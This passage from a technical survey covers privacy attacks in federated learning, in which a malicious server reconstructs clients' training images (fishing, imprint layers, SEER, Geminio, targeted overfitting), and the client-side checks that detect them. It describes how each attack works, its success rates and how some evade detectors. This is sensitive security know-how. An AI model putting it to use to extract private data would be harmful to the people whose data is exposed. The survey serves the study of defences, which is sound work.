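That experiment showed only three reconstructions from the fishing attack. A larger one used 100 batches of 128 images and flagged any score above 5, which means that one example accounts for more than 83% of the total length in some layer. Garov and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, exceeded 19 decibels. The next part of this section explains SEER, their own attack.

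| Attack | Batches with a recovered image | Recovered without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing, multiplier 400 | 77% | 4% |
| Fishing, multiplier 100 | 63% | 8% |
| Fishing, multiplier 50 | 52% | 4% |
| Fishing, multiplier 12.5 | 8% | 1% |
| SEER | 90% | 90% |

The score therefore caught most of the successful fishing attacks, but at a multiplier of 100 it missed about one in eight. Garov and colleagues also chose the threshold based on their earlier results on the same dataset, and they don't report its false positive rate. Their result for the attack at full strength is consistent with an independent run in *Hear No Evil*, where fishing raised the highest score from 0.027 to infinity on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

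Honest models sometimes score high too, and Garov and colleagues mention overfitting as one cause. When a model has memorised nearly all of a client's data, the rate $p - 1$ is close to zero for those examples. They then have almost no gradient, so a single example that the model still gets wrong can dominate the batch. Wen and colleagues had already objected that a client checking per-example gradients would reject honest models for this reason.

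Garov and colleagues call this behaviour desirable. The score measures vulnerability, and the example is exposed whether or not anybody meant to expose it. Carletti and colleagues instead count such alarms as false positives. Both views are reasonable, because the first concerns whether data is exposed and the second whether the server is attacking. A client that wants to protect its data should withhold the update or try a different batch whether or not the server is malicious, but it needs more evidence than a high D-SNR to accuse the server.

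### Why an imprint attack passes

*Hear No Evil* reports an attack that leaves the score almost unchanged. It compares the D-SNR of each layer of a ResNet-18 before and after adding the 128-bin imprint layer from the previous section. The values stayed close to 0, even though the imprint layer's weights are conspicuous.

The imprint attack works even when no single example's gradient dominates. Many examples activate the same neurons and contribute gradients of similar size, and the server then isolates one example's gradient by subtracting the gradients of two neighbouring neurons. In the previous section's example, the input (2, 3) activated one neuron and (6, 1) activated both. Over the whole layer, their gradients have lengths of about 1.8 and 4.3, so the D-SNR is 2.4, well below the threshold of 5. (With only two examples, it can't be lower than 1.) Yet the subtraction exactly recovers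 (2, 3), the input with the smaller gradient.

Wang and Li also suggest that the calculation may have left out the inserted layer. If so, their measurement is weak evidence about the score, but the argument about subtraction still holds.

A client could try to close the gap by computing the ratio for each neuron instead of each layer, which would expose any neuron that only one example activates. But such neurons are also common in honest models, as Boenisch and colleagues found with their randomly initialised layer, so a client with a linear layer near its input would probably get an alarm in every round. Using D-SNR alongside the parameter checks works better, because those checks easily catch imprint layers. Garov and colleagues proposed D-SNR for attacks that make one example dominate, and relied on the weights and architecture to detect the others.

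The score also compares only the client's own examples, so it can miss the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. In that attack, the server sends the other clients models that produce zero gradients, so the securely aggregated total contains only the target's update. The gradients within the target's batch can look normal.

### SEER: isolating an example in a hidden space

Garov and colleagues designed the SEER attack (Secret Embedding and Reconstruction) to pass both kinds of check. The server trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using public or other auxiliary images to simulate a client's batches.

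The decoder has two parts. A disaggregator $d$ maps the gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, and a reconstructor $r$ turns that list into an image. The disaggregator is linear, so applying it to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and adding up:

$$d\Big(\sum_i g_i\Big) = \sum_i d(g_i)$$

The server chooses a property that it hopes only one image in the batch will have, such as being the brightest. It then trains the model and decoder together so that $d(g_i)$ is close to zero for every other image. Only the target's contribution survives, even though the client has sent the sum. The training loss has two parts:

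$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r(d(g_{\text{rec}})) - x_{\text{rec}} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{nul}} \lVert d(g_i) \rVert^2$$

The first part measures how far the reconstruction is from the target image $x_{\text{rec}}$. The second penalises whatever remains of the images that the disaggregator should remove, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

A small example shows why D-SNR misses this. Three images have the gradients (1, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the third is the target. The gradients all have the same length, so the D-SNR is 0.5, the lowest possible for a batch of three. The client sends their sum, (4, 5). The server's secret map doubles the first number and subtracts the second, which turns (1, 2) into 0 and (2, 1) into 3. Applied to the sum, it gives 2 × 4 − 5 = 3, the target's value.

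The client can't expose the attack by searching for such a map itself. A real gradient has millions of entries and a batch has at most a few hundred examples, so some linear map will isolate almost any example in almost any model. SEER is dangerous because the server already has a map that works on batches it has never seen, and the client can't test for that without knowing the map.

In the D-SNR experiment, four SEER models had scores indistinguishable from those of the ordinary checkpoints. Garov and colleagues also reconstructed an image of a car from a batch that scored between 0.62 and 0.72, which was lower than the score of any fishing attack they plotted.

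### The 1/e limit and how batch normalisation lifts it

Fishing and SEER both need exactly one example to stand out, and with a fixed property this often fails. Suppose the server looks for images brighter than some fixed level, and each of the $M$ images in a batch independently exceeds it with probability $q$. The chance that exactly one does is

$$P = M q (1-q)^{M-1}$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $M(1-q)^{M-2}(1 - Mq)$, which is zero at $q = 1/M$. The best level is therefore one that a single image in the batch exceeds on average, and the chance of success is then

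$$P = \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{M-1}$$

The server catches exactly one image in 50% of batches of two, 38.7% of batches of ten and 36.9% of batches of 128. As batches grow, this share falls towards $1/e$, or about 36.8%. In the remaining batches, the server catches either nothing or a mixture of images.

Wen and colleagues attacked 100 users who each held ten images of the target class. The formula and its counterparts for other counts predict no image in 35% of attempts, exactly one in 39%, two in 19% and three or more in 7%. The measured figures were close, at 35%, 39%, 18% and 8%.

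A relative property such as "the brightest image in the batch" would avoid the problem, because exactly one image in every batch has it, barring ties. But most networks process each image separately, so an image's gradient depends only on that image and its label, not on whether another image in the batch is brighter.

Batch normalisation removes this obstacle. It is a common type of layer that rescales each value $h_i$ using the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of the whole batch, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero:

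$$\hat{h}_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}$$

If one batch of images has brightness values 1, 2, 3 and 6 and another has 6, 7, 8 and 11, one image in the first batch and all four in the second exceed a fixed cutoff of 5. Normalising each batch turns both sets of values into −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so exactly one image in each batch exceeds a cutoff of 1.

This removes the 1/e limit but doesn't guarantee success, since two images may be almost equally bright. In experiments, SEER could isolate one image in more than 90% of batches.

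### How well SEER works

All the main experiments used ResNet-18, which contains batch normalisation. The table gives the share of attacks that recovered an image when the target was the brightest one. In the last two columns, several clients split the images between them and used secure aggregation.

| Total images | CIFAR-10, one client | CIFAR-100, one client | CIFAR-10, four clients | CIFAR-10, eight clients |
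|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 89.4% | 95.6% | 41.4% | 41.3% |
| 128 | 94.2% | 94.7% | 44.2% | 40.6% |
| 256 | 93.5% | 98.1% | 51.9% | 41.9% |
| 512 | 87.8% | 95.0% | 52.9% | 51.7% |

On ImageNet, with larger images and batches of 64, the attack succeeded on 82.1% of batches. Success means recovering one image from a batch, so a server that succeeds on a batch of 512 recovers about 0.2% of the images. The imprint module recovers a far larger share, but a client can detect it immediately.

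Secure aggregation roughly halves the success rate because each client normalises only its own batch. The server can still single out the brightest image within one client, but it can't make the model compare images across clients. It has to use a fixed cutoff on normalised brightness, which works only if a single client has an image above it. The same algebra as before, applied to clients instead of images, gives a success rate of at most 42% for four clients and 39% for eight. The measured rates are mostly higher, and Garov and colleagues suspect that the model partly learned to isolate an image within each client separately.

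The attacker needs little knowledge of the client's data. A model and decoder trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, succeeded on 98% of batches of medical skin photographs. Training on only 2,500 images still gave a success rate of about 81%. Strongly non-IID data made little difference.

The batch size matters more, since a model trained to attack batches of 128 succeeded on 67.5% of batches of 256 but only 42% of batches of 64. A client that chose its own batch size without telling the server would therefore get some protection, at least until the attacker trained for a range of sizes. Clients can also limit the length of each gradient and add noise. When the noise was 0.5% of that limit, 84% of the attacks still worked, but none worked when it was 1%. Garov and colleagues consider the necessary noise impractical, but they report only its effect on reconstruction, not its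 effect on the model's accuracy.

Preparing the attack takes a lot of computation, but not a prohibitive amount. Each CIFAR model took less than seven days to train on one data-centre GPU, and the ImageNet model took fourteen. The server needs a new model for each combination of dataset, property and approximate batch size.

### Would SEER fail in realistic training?

Wang and Li argue that SEER is much less threatening than these results suggest, because it depends on batch normalisation and on clients that send a single gradient.

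SEER relies on batch normalisation to link the examples in a batch. Without that link, it can't target the brightest image in whatever batch arrives. Layer normalisation, which is standard in Transformers, and group normalisation, which some image models use, don't provide the link because they treat each example separately. Batch normalisation also tends to work badly in federated learning when clients have small or non-IID batches, so a federation has reasons to avoid it besides security.

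But Wang and Li go too far when they conclude that this makes SEER ineffective. By their own argument, the attack is again subject to the 1/e limit, which still allows it to succeed on more than a third of batches. If a server could achieve that rate in five rounds with fresh data each time, it would have about a 90% chance of stealing at least one image. The attack might do worse than the limit without batch normalisation, because the network may also be harder to train for this purpose. Confirming that would require an experiment, and Wang and Li tested only an honest ResNet-18 and the fishing attack, not SEER.

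The results of Garov and colleagues don't settle the matter either. They compared the "brightest in the batch" version of SEER with the version for secure aggregation, using one client and batches of 128. The success rates were 94.2% and 54.4%, respectively. The difference shows how much the attack gains from a purely relative property, but both networks contained batch normalisation, which is presumably why even the weaker version beat the 1/e limit.

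The objection about FedAvg is that a client's local training overwrites the malicious weights. The client trains to classify images, while the server chose the weights to leak them, so each local step moves the model away from the state that the decoder expects. Wang and Li call this an "insurmountable barrier". They support it with an experiment in which Garov and colleagues started from a SEER model, trained it normally with eight clients and then tried the original decoder again:

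| Further rounds of training | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% |
| 1 | 94.6% |
| 2 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 89.2% |
| 4 | 25.8% |
| 5 | 6.1% |

The decoder stops working once the model has changed enough. However, the test applied an old decoder to a later model, and the client returned a single gradient in every case. In FedAvg, the client starts from exactly the weights that the server prepared and returns the combined effect of several steps. The decoder probably still works during the first of these steps, judging by the first three rows.

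A better reason to expect SEER to struggle under FedAvg is that an update can combine gradients from several batches. If a client takes five steps on five different batches, its update is proportional to the sum of five gradients. The disaggregator leaves one image from each, so even if the weights hardly moved, the server would get a blend of five images. A client that used the same batch for every step would not have this protection, because the disaggregator would leave the same image each time. An attacker could also train the decoder on simulated FedAvg updates from the start. Garov and colleagues suggested adjusting the decoder after every round, but left that to future work.

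*Hear No Evil* gives a mainly theoretical analysis of SEER, according to Carletti and colleagues, who later ran the attack with its original code. They detected it in every attack round by comparing the new model's behaviour with that of the client's previous model. They kept the original ResNet-18 and training scheme and measured detection rather than reconstruction, so how much client data SEER could reconstruct without batch normalisation or under FedAvg remains untested.

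## Comparing the model's behaviour with earlier rounds

When a server trains a model to leak images, the model usually gets worse at its official task. A client can notice this by comparing the model with an earlier one, even if the weights look ordinary and no gradient stands out. In experiments by Carletti and colleagues, the model's accuracy on a victim's own 64 images collapsed at round 150, when the server sent a manipulated model.

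A client can run the model it has just received and the model it trained the last time it took part on the same local data, then compare their losses and gradients. The comparison must come before local training because, as Gomes, Mendes and Vilela point out in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, training a manipulated model on local data can hide the drop in performance.

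### Geminio and its loss spikes

*Geminio* (Shan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that lets the server choose what to steal by typing a description, such as "any weapon?" or "human faces". The description need not relate to the model's task. In one demonstration, the clients were training a facial-expression classifier, and the server recovered images of people with a beard and glasses.

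The server needs a collection of auxiliary images, which can come from a public dataset and need no labels. It also needs a vision-language model such as CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. For each image $i$ in a batch, the vision-language model gives a similarity $s_i$ to the query, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

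The server then trains the shared model on these images, multiplying each image's loss by $1 - \alpha_i$ and normalising over the batch. The model learns to do well on images that don't match the query, and the normalisation raises the loss on images that do. This takes less than eight minutes per query on a two-GPU machine when the image features are computed in advance, whereas SEER takes days.

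As in the fishing attack, the images with high losses then dominate the update, and an existing reconstruction method recovers them.

Shan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, using its 20 broad classes as the task and its 100 narrower class names as queries. With batches of 256, the attack isolated 65% of the images matching the query, and 66% of the images it isolated did match. An image counted as isolated if its gradient in the output layer pointed in nearly the same direction as the whole batch's, so these figures don't measure how many images were reconstructed. Reconstruction quality dropped quickly with more than about 16 matching images.

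Geminio doesn't depend on batch normalisation, and it worked better on a vision transformer than on ResNet-34. It also worked with FedAvg in a demonstration where the client trained on 256 images in 32 local steps of 8 images each, and the server recovered a picture of a safe. With FedAvg, the server has to assign a very small learning rate, such as one in a million, so that local training doesn't undo the manipulation. A client can see its learning rate, and an honest server has little reason to ask for 32 steps that barely change the model.

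The weights are less revealing. The largest one in a Geminio model was 1.64, compared with 0.35 in a clean model and 2,773 under the fishing attack. The losses of individual images did reveal the attack. Shan and colleagues plotted the losses of eight photographs from a batch of sombrero images, using the query "human faces", and the two that showed faces had much higher losses than the other six. They call loss inspection promising, but a server could train the model to keep these losses down.

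### The loss check

Carletti and colleagues turned this into a test with four conditions. The client computes the loss of every local example under the old and new models, and rejects the new model if at least two of the conditions hold.

| Condition | Conservative | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest new loss exceeds | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| and is more than this many times the largest old loss | 20 | 10 | 1 |
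| The share of examples with unusually high loss exceeds | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| The 95th percentile of the losses grows by a factor above | 3 | 3 | 0.8 |
| The coefficient of variation grows by a factor above | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The first two rows make up one condition. An example's loss is "unusually high" if it is more than three standard deviations above the old mean ($\ell_i^{\text{new}} > \mu_{\text{old}} + 3\sigma_{\text{old}}$). The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, $\sigma/\mu$, and it rises when a few examples have far higher losses than the rest.

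Suppose a client has 100 images. Under its old model, the losses have a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5, a 95th percentile of 1.5 and a maximum of 3. The server sends a Geminio model with a loss of 40 on the six images that match its query and 0.001 on the others. The largest loss is now 13 times the old one, the 95th percentile rises from 1.5 to 40, and the coefficient of variation rises from 1 to about 4. Only 6% of the images are above the outlier threshold of 2, so the outlier condition is not met, but the other three are, and the client rejects the model.

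A narrower query comes closer to passing the loss check. If only two images match, the 95th percentile stays low, and the client gets exactly the two votes it needs to flag the model, from the maximum and the coefficient of variation. If the server also lowers the loss on those two images from 40 to 8, the maximum no longer adds a vote and the model passes. This barely weakens the attack, because the error signal $p - 1$ is within 0.0004 of its limit when the loss is 8.

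### The gradient check

The second test checks whether the gradients have become too small. Carletti and colleagues designed it to detect SEER, the learned attack that Garov and colleagues built to look normal in both weights and gradients. They found that a SEER model produces much smaller gradients than the legitimate model that preceded it. D-SNR can't detect this, because its score doesn't change when all the gradients shrink by the same factor.

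The client computes the length of each example's gradient under both models and takes the mean $\mu_g$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_g$. The relative falls are

$$r_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\mu_g^{\text{old}} - \mu_g^{\text{new}}}{\mu_g^{\text{old}}} \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \frac{\sigma_g^{\text{old}} - \sigma_g^{\text{new}}}{\sigma_g^{\text{old}}}$$

With the standard thresholds, there is one vote against the model if the mean has fallen by more than 50%, one if the standard deviation has fallen by more than 20%, and one if the new mean is below a tenth of the old one. The client rejects the model if there are at least two votes. A fall to below a tenth also passes the 50% threshold, so it is enough by itself. A smaller fall in the mean leads to rejection only if the gradients have also become more uniform.

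The gradient check can also help against a narrow Geminio query. In the example with two matching images, the other 98 have almost no gradient, so the average error signal falls from roughly 0.3 to 0.02. If the gradient lengths follow the error signals, the client rejects the model even when the loss check passes it. This wouldn't work if the client's old model had memorised its data, because the old gradients would already have been close to zero.

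The conservative thresholds for the two falls are 80% and 40%. The aggressive thresholds are both 0.001%, so low that the detector would flag an honest model for improving slightly. These aggressive values are useful for little besides plotting a curve of the detector's performance.

### Every attack caught, and some false alarms

Carletti and colleagues simulated a malicious server with 10 clients over 200 rounds and with 100 clients over 100 rounds. They gave the clients different mixes of classes and made a fifth of them victims, with smaller datasets than the rest. The server was honest except in a few attack rounds near the beginning, middle and end of training, when it sent the manipulated model to its victims and the legitimate one to everyone else. (The attack rounds were probably 2, 50, 150 and 200 with 10 clients and 2, 40, 80 and 100 with 100 clients. The paper prints them the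 other way round, which is impossible in a run of 100 rounds.)

The experiments ran the original code of four attacks on five image datasets, ten times for each combination. The attacker had the dataset's own test images as auxiliary data, which gave it an advantage. The client ran the loss check, the gradient check and the weight scores described earlier, with standard thresholds, and an alarm from any one counted as a detection.

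The true positive rate was 1.000 in all 22 settings. The false positive rates varied more:

| Attack | Dataset and network | False positive rate, 10 clients | False positive rate, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-MIA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.339 | 0.001 |
| Scale-MIA | Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.243 | 0.001 |
| Scale-MIA | Tiny-ImageNet, small convolutional network | 0.000 | 0.000 |
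| Paired weights | Fashion-MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Paired weights | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| SEER | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| SEER | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.073 | 0.009 |
| SEER | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Geminio | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Geminio | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Geminio | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

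Most of these rates are excellent, but the exceptions would produce many false alarms. If a server attacks once in 200 rounds, a client with a false-positive rate of 0.073 catches the attack but also raises about 15 false alarms (0.073 × 199), so only about one alarm in 16 is real. At a rate of 0.339, the client would raise about 67 false alarms and skip a third of the honest rounds.

The false alarm rates varied widely between runs. The average of 0.073 had a standard deviation of 0.081, and the average of 0.243 had a standard deviation of 0.218, so some victims must have had hardly any false alarms and others far more than the average.

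An honest round is the same whichever attack the server is planning, so the differences between the rows must come mostly from the training set-up. CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 10 clients appears twice, with false positive rates of 0.339 and 0.073. Carletti and colleagues copied the training scheme and the size of the victims' datasets from each attack's original paper, which probably explains the gap. A federation therefore has to measure its own false positive rate instead of taking it from this table.

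### Where the false alarms come from

Carletti and colleagues attribute the false alarms in the two worst settings mainly to the loss check. They don't explain why it fails there, but a likely cause is that the client compares the new global model with one it has just fitted to its own few examples.

Suppose a client has nearly memorised its data, so that the old losses have a mean of 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.03 and a 95th percentile of 0.08. The server honestly averages this client's model with the others, and the result fits the client's data less well. If 40% of the examples now have a loss above 0.11 (the old mean plus three standard deviations) and the 95th percentile is 1, two conditions hold and the client rejects an honest model. With the conservative thresholds, the client would accept it, because they require more than half of the examples to have a loss above 0.11.

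That fits the measurements. Conservative thresholds reduced the two worst false positive rates from 0.339 to 0.041 and from 0.243 to 0.037. At these lower rates, a run with 199 honest rounds would produce about eight and seven false alarms.

Carletti and colleagues report that the detection rate stayed close to 1 at these thresholds. Their published curve covers 30 settings from conservative to aggressive, and the area under it is 0.974, where 1 would mean perfect separation and 0.5 guessing. But the curve is for Scale-MIA, which the weight scores detect without the loss or gradient checks, so it provides little evidence of how well conservative thresholds work against SEER and Geminio, which require the behavioural checks.

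Uneven data was not the main problem in these experiments. When Carletti and colleagues repeated the tests of the two learned attacks with the same mix of classes for every client, most false positive rates were again close to zero, but the rate for Geminio on Tiny-ImageNet with 10 clients rose from 0.000 to 0.228. They ran each of these tests only three times and do not explain the increase.

### A test on real users

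The experiments of Gomes and colleagues better show what happens with real non-IID data. In their attack, the server already has most of a person's record and tries to infer one missing attribute. It trains a few neurons so that the sign of their gradient reveals the attribute's value. This damages the rest of the model so badly that its predictions are about as accurate as guessing.

They tried three detectors, all of which compare the new model with the one the client *received* in the previous round. The first raises an alarm if accuracy on local data falls by more than three standard deviations. The second watches ROC AUC, a measure of how well the model ranks positive examples above negative ones, and raises an alarm if it changes by more than a threshold. The third compares the weights of each neuron. It sorts them into bins and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old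 shares $P_i$ and the new shares $Q_i$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the distribution hasn't changed. If the divergence is too large, the client restores the neuron's old weights and continues training, so it loses only a few updated weights to a false alarm rather than the whole round.

One of the datasets contained about 65,000 permission requests that 93 Android users had answered on their own phones, with each user as one client. The AUC detector caught about 90% of the attacks on this data, and 100% on a dataset of celebrity photographs that Gomes and colleagues had divided at random. The accuracy detector did worse, catching at most 80% of one kind of attack on the phone data. The weight detector caught nearly all the attacks on both datasets.

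These rates are somewhat higher than a client could expect in practice, because Gomes and colleagues assumed the best possible thresholds for the AUC and weight detectors. A real client has to choose its thresholds before seeing an attack.

A few users caused most of the false alarms from the accuracy and AUC detectors, because the model's performance on their data fluctuated in the early rounds. Missed attacks were more common among users for whom the model was already poor, since a score close to guessing can't drop much further. In both cases, the detectors work worst for people with unusual data. If these users keep dropping out because of false alarms, the model will also learn less from their data.

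### What the checks cost

On a data-centre GPU, the loss check of Carletti and colleagues took 1.4 seconds for ResNet-18, 3.1 for ResNet-34 and 13.8 for the small convolutional network. The gradient check took longer, at 10.5, 18.9 and 16.1 seconds, because it needs a separate gradient for every example under both models, while the loss check only runs each example through them. A hospital has time to run either check in every round. Both would take much longer on a phone, but nobody has published a measurement.

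A client whose data stays the same could save about half the work. The checks use only a few summary numbers from the old model, such as the mean and maximum loss, so the client could compute these at the end of its last round and store them instead of the model. It would need the old model again only if its data changed.

### First rounds and long absences

A client taking part for the first time has no earlier rounds to compare with. Shan and colleagues note that a server can exploit this by targeting new clients or by selecting its victims less often.

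If the federation starts from a public pre-trained model, a client can check that the first model it receives matches it. Otherwise, Carletti and colleagues suggest comparing the first model with a freshly initialised one. They tested this with only 30% of the clients participating in each round, so some victims took part for the first time in an attack round. The area under the curve was 0.989 for SEER and 0.991 for Geminio with 10 clients, and 0.999 for both with 100 clients.

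Those results are good, but they mostly cover short absences. With 30% participation, a client has less than a 3% chance of missing ten rounds in a row. In a system with millions of phones, a phone may be away for hundreds of rounds or never return. The test also used only Tiny-ImageNet, on which the same two attacks had produced almost no false alarms with full participation, and left out the datasets where false alarms had been a problem.

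A random baseline could also cause false alarms late in training. With ten classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.1, so the error signal has a size of 0.9. If a well-trained honest model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, its error signal has a size of 0.05. If the gradients shrink in proportion, they fall by 94%, and a newcomer running the gradient check would reject the honest model because it is well trained. The experiment would probably not have shown these false alarms, because Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and models are seldom that confident on it.

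### A warm-up instead of an old model

*Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li) proposes a detector that doesn't need data from earlier rounds. Before training starts, the client runs a warm-up of five training steps on 128 randomly chosen local examples and tracks how the model changes between steps. The client sends nothing off the device during this warm-up.

The client monitors the layers that attacks usually target: the first and last fully connected layers, the first convolutional layer, up to three batch-normalisation layers and, in a Transformer, the first and last attention layers. In each it records the mean, the standard deviation and the largest absolute value of the weights and biases, or of the outputs in the case of batch normalisation. It compares every new value $x$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the values recorded so far:

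$$Z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A large score for any of them marks the model as malicious. The whole procedure took 0.72 to 0.88 seconds on a desktop graphics card.

With so few steps, the scores are volatile. If a statistic has been 2.00, 2.01, 1.99 and 2.00, its standard deviation is about 0.007, and a new value of 2.05 gets a score of 7 for a change of 2.5%. In a ResNet-18 trained without an attack, the highest scores stayed below 4,000 over many rounds, so scores of that size have to be treated as normal.

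Wang and Li report results for one attack, fishing, on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The mean of the last layer's biases scored about 97.5 billion, far above anything in the honest model. The standard deviation of that layer's weights scored only about 2,160, below the honest model's peak. The biases make the attack obvious, but a client could have found it just by looking at them, because the server sets nearly all of them to 1,000 in this attack.

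For their honest baseline, Wang and Li trained a single network centrally, without clients or non-IID data. They give no false positive rate and no value for the threshold. They monitor the batch-normalisation layers specifically to catch SEER, but they support their claim that the detector covers the "full spectrum" of known attacks with evidence from fishing alone, which D-SNR and the weight scores already detect. Carletti and colleagues also object to the fixed list of layers, because an attacker may use others.

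### A server that was malicious from the start

Comparing the model with one from an earlier round assumes that the server hadn't manipulated the earlier one. If the server has sent a victim manipulated models from the beginning, the victim may see no sudden change in behaviour. The server can still train a useful model during the attack. In Geminio, it does so with the other clients and discards the victim's updates.

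How much the client can still detect depends on the training scheme. In FedSGD, the client's old model is at most one step away from the one the server last sent, so the client would be comparing two manipulated models. In FedAvg, several steps of local training partly repair the model on the client's data, so the next manipulated model may look worse by comparison. But the tiny learning rate that Geminio needs under FedAvg would prevent most of that repair. A server can also change the model gradually so that no single round stands out.

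A hospital with enough data could train its own reference model from random weights that the server hasn't influenced, but a phone with a few dozen photographs could not. The hospital would have to compare its model with the server's on examples held out of training, because a model trained on a small dataset will perform misleadingly well on the data it has memorised.

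## Planting a signal to test whether the server aggregates honestly

A server can also attack without altering any weights, by choosing whose updates it averages. The model it sends back then comes from ordinary training, and the victim's losses don't rise, so the checks described so far are unlikely to detect this attack. A client can instead plant a signal in its own update and measure how much of the signal appears in the next global model.

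### A model built from the victim's own updates

El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini (2026), in *Poison to Detect*, call this attack targeted overfitting. The server aggregates twice in each round. Most clients receive the average of everyone's models, but the victims receive an average of only the victims' models:

$$W = \mathcal{A}\big(\{W_i\}_{i \in S}\big) \qquad \tilde{W} = \mathcal{A}\big(\{W_i\}_{i \in S_{\text{mal}}}\big)$$

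Here $S$ is the set of all clients in the round, $S_{\text{mal}}$ is the set of victims, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation rule, such as FedAvg. There may be only one victim.

In the toy FedAvg round described earlier, a server that targets client A returns A's own model value, 1.5, instead of the honest average, 3.75. Two more local steps take A's model to 1.75 and then 1.875, and every further round brings it closer to 2, A's only example. A neural network also moves towards memorising the victim's data if no other client's update pulls it away.

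Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, had already tested a server that isolates one of four participants in this way. Isolation raised the accuracy of membership inference from 85.1% to 89.0% for one network trained on CIFAR-100, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy on hospital discharge records rose from 66.4% to 69.3%.

El Mestari and colleagues used a simpler form of membership inference, which applies a threshold to the model's loss on a record, and found larger effects. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is random guessing) and the generalisation gap, which is how much higher the model's loss is on other data than on the victim's own.

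| Dataset | AUC, honest server | AUC, attack | Gap, honest server | Gap, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.511 | 0.701 | 0.048 | 0.856 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.504 | 0.655 | 0.161 | 0.740 |
| PathMNIST (tissue images) | 0.751 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 2.619 |

Honest training on PathMNIST leaked more membership information than the attack did on MNIST. A hospital that rules out targeted overfitting may therefore still reveal which records it trained on.

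Secure aggregation can block the attack if its masks cancel only when the server sums the updates from all clients. The tests below are mainly for federations without that protection.

### Two checks that need no planted signal

If the attack has one victim and the server uses plain FedAvg, the victim gets back exactly the model it sent, so it can detect the attack by comparing the two models.

El Mestari and colleagues point out that the comparison becomes unreliable if the server uses an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts each step according to earlier ones. The returned model then differs from the client's by a varying amount, even if the server used no other updates. The comparison also fails when there are several victims, because each one receives a mixture of their updates.

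A client can also keep some examples out of training and check whether the model improves much more on the training examples than on the held-out ones. A large gap would indicate memorisation, but a small or unusual dataset can cause the same gap even when the server is honest.

### Flipped labels

The first planted signal is a set of deliberately wrong labels. The client relabels a fraction $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ of the examples in its rarest class as the next class in the list, so some images of a 3 might be labelled 4. It chooses the rarest class to do as little damage as possible and to avoid triggering the server's own defences. SplitGuard, a detector for the related method of split learning, uses a similar probe.

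The client trains on this data and measures how often its local model gives the wrong labels it has just learned. When the next global model arrives, it measures this again. The difference is the poison effectiveness score:

$$\text{PES} = \text{Acc}(M_{\text{local}}, D_{\text{flip}}) - \text{Acc}(M_{\text{agg}}, D_{\text{flip}})$$

Honest aggregation should correct the wrong labels, because the other clients have learned the right ones. Suppose the local model reproduces 18 of 20 flipped labels and the honest global model reproduces 2. The score is the difference between the two rates, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the server returns the client's own model, the score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The client raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold, set at a low percentile of the scores from rounds the client believes were honest.

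The model typically needs four to seven passes over the data to learn the wrong labels. A client that trains too briefly will get false alarms, because the score is 0 when neither the local nor the global model reproduces any of the flipped labels, just as in an attack. A client should therefore ignore the result unless its local model has high accuracy on the flipped labels.

Very uneven data can also leave a client with nothing to test. The published procedure rounds down the number of examples to flip, so at a flip ratio of 0.1, a client with fewer than ten examples of its rarest class flips none.

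### A private trigger

For the second test, the client plants a backdoor in its own update. It stamps a small pattern, such as a white square in the corner, on some of its images and gives them all the same target label. After aggregation, it measures how often the global model assigns that label to stamped images:

$$S = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{the global model assigns } x \text{ the target label}\right]$$

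The sum runs over the $m$ stamped test images. Honest averaging should dilute the trigger, so the client raises an alarm if $S$ is at or *above* a threshold $\theta$.

El Mestari and colleagues give two ways to choose the threshold. One takes a high percentile, such as the 95th, of the scores from honest rounds. The other needs no earlier rounds. It assumes that an honest model assigns the target label to a stamped image only by chance, with probability $p_0$, and finds the smallest number of hits that would be rare enough:

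$$\theta = \frac{k^*}{m}, \qquad k^* = \min\{k : \Pr[\text{Bin}(m, p_0) \ge k] \le f_{\text{FP}}\}$$

$\text{Bin}(m, p_0)$ is the number of hits in $m$ independent tries, and $f_{\text{FP}}$ is the false positive rate the client will accept. With 20 test images, ten classes and a limit of 5%, $p_0$ is 0.1 and the model should score about two hits if the server is honest. The chance of four or more hits is 13.3%, which is above the limit, and the chance of five or more is 4.3%. The client therefore raises an alarm at five hits, a threshold of 0.25. Even if the assumption holds, the client should expect about four false alarms in 100 honest rounds.

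The trigger test takes about half as long as the label test because the client evaluates only the global model.

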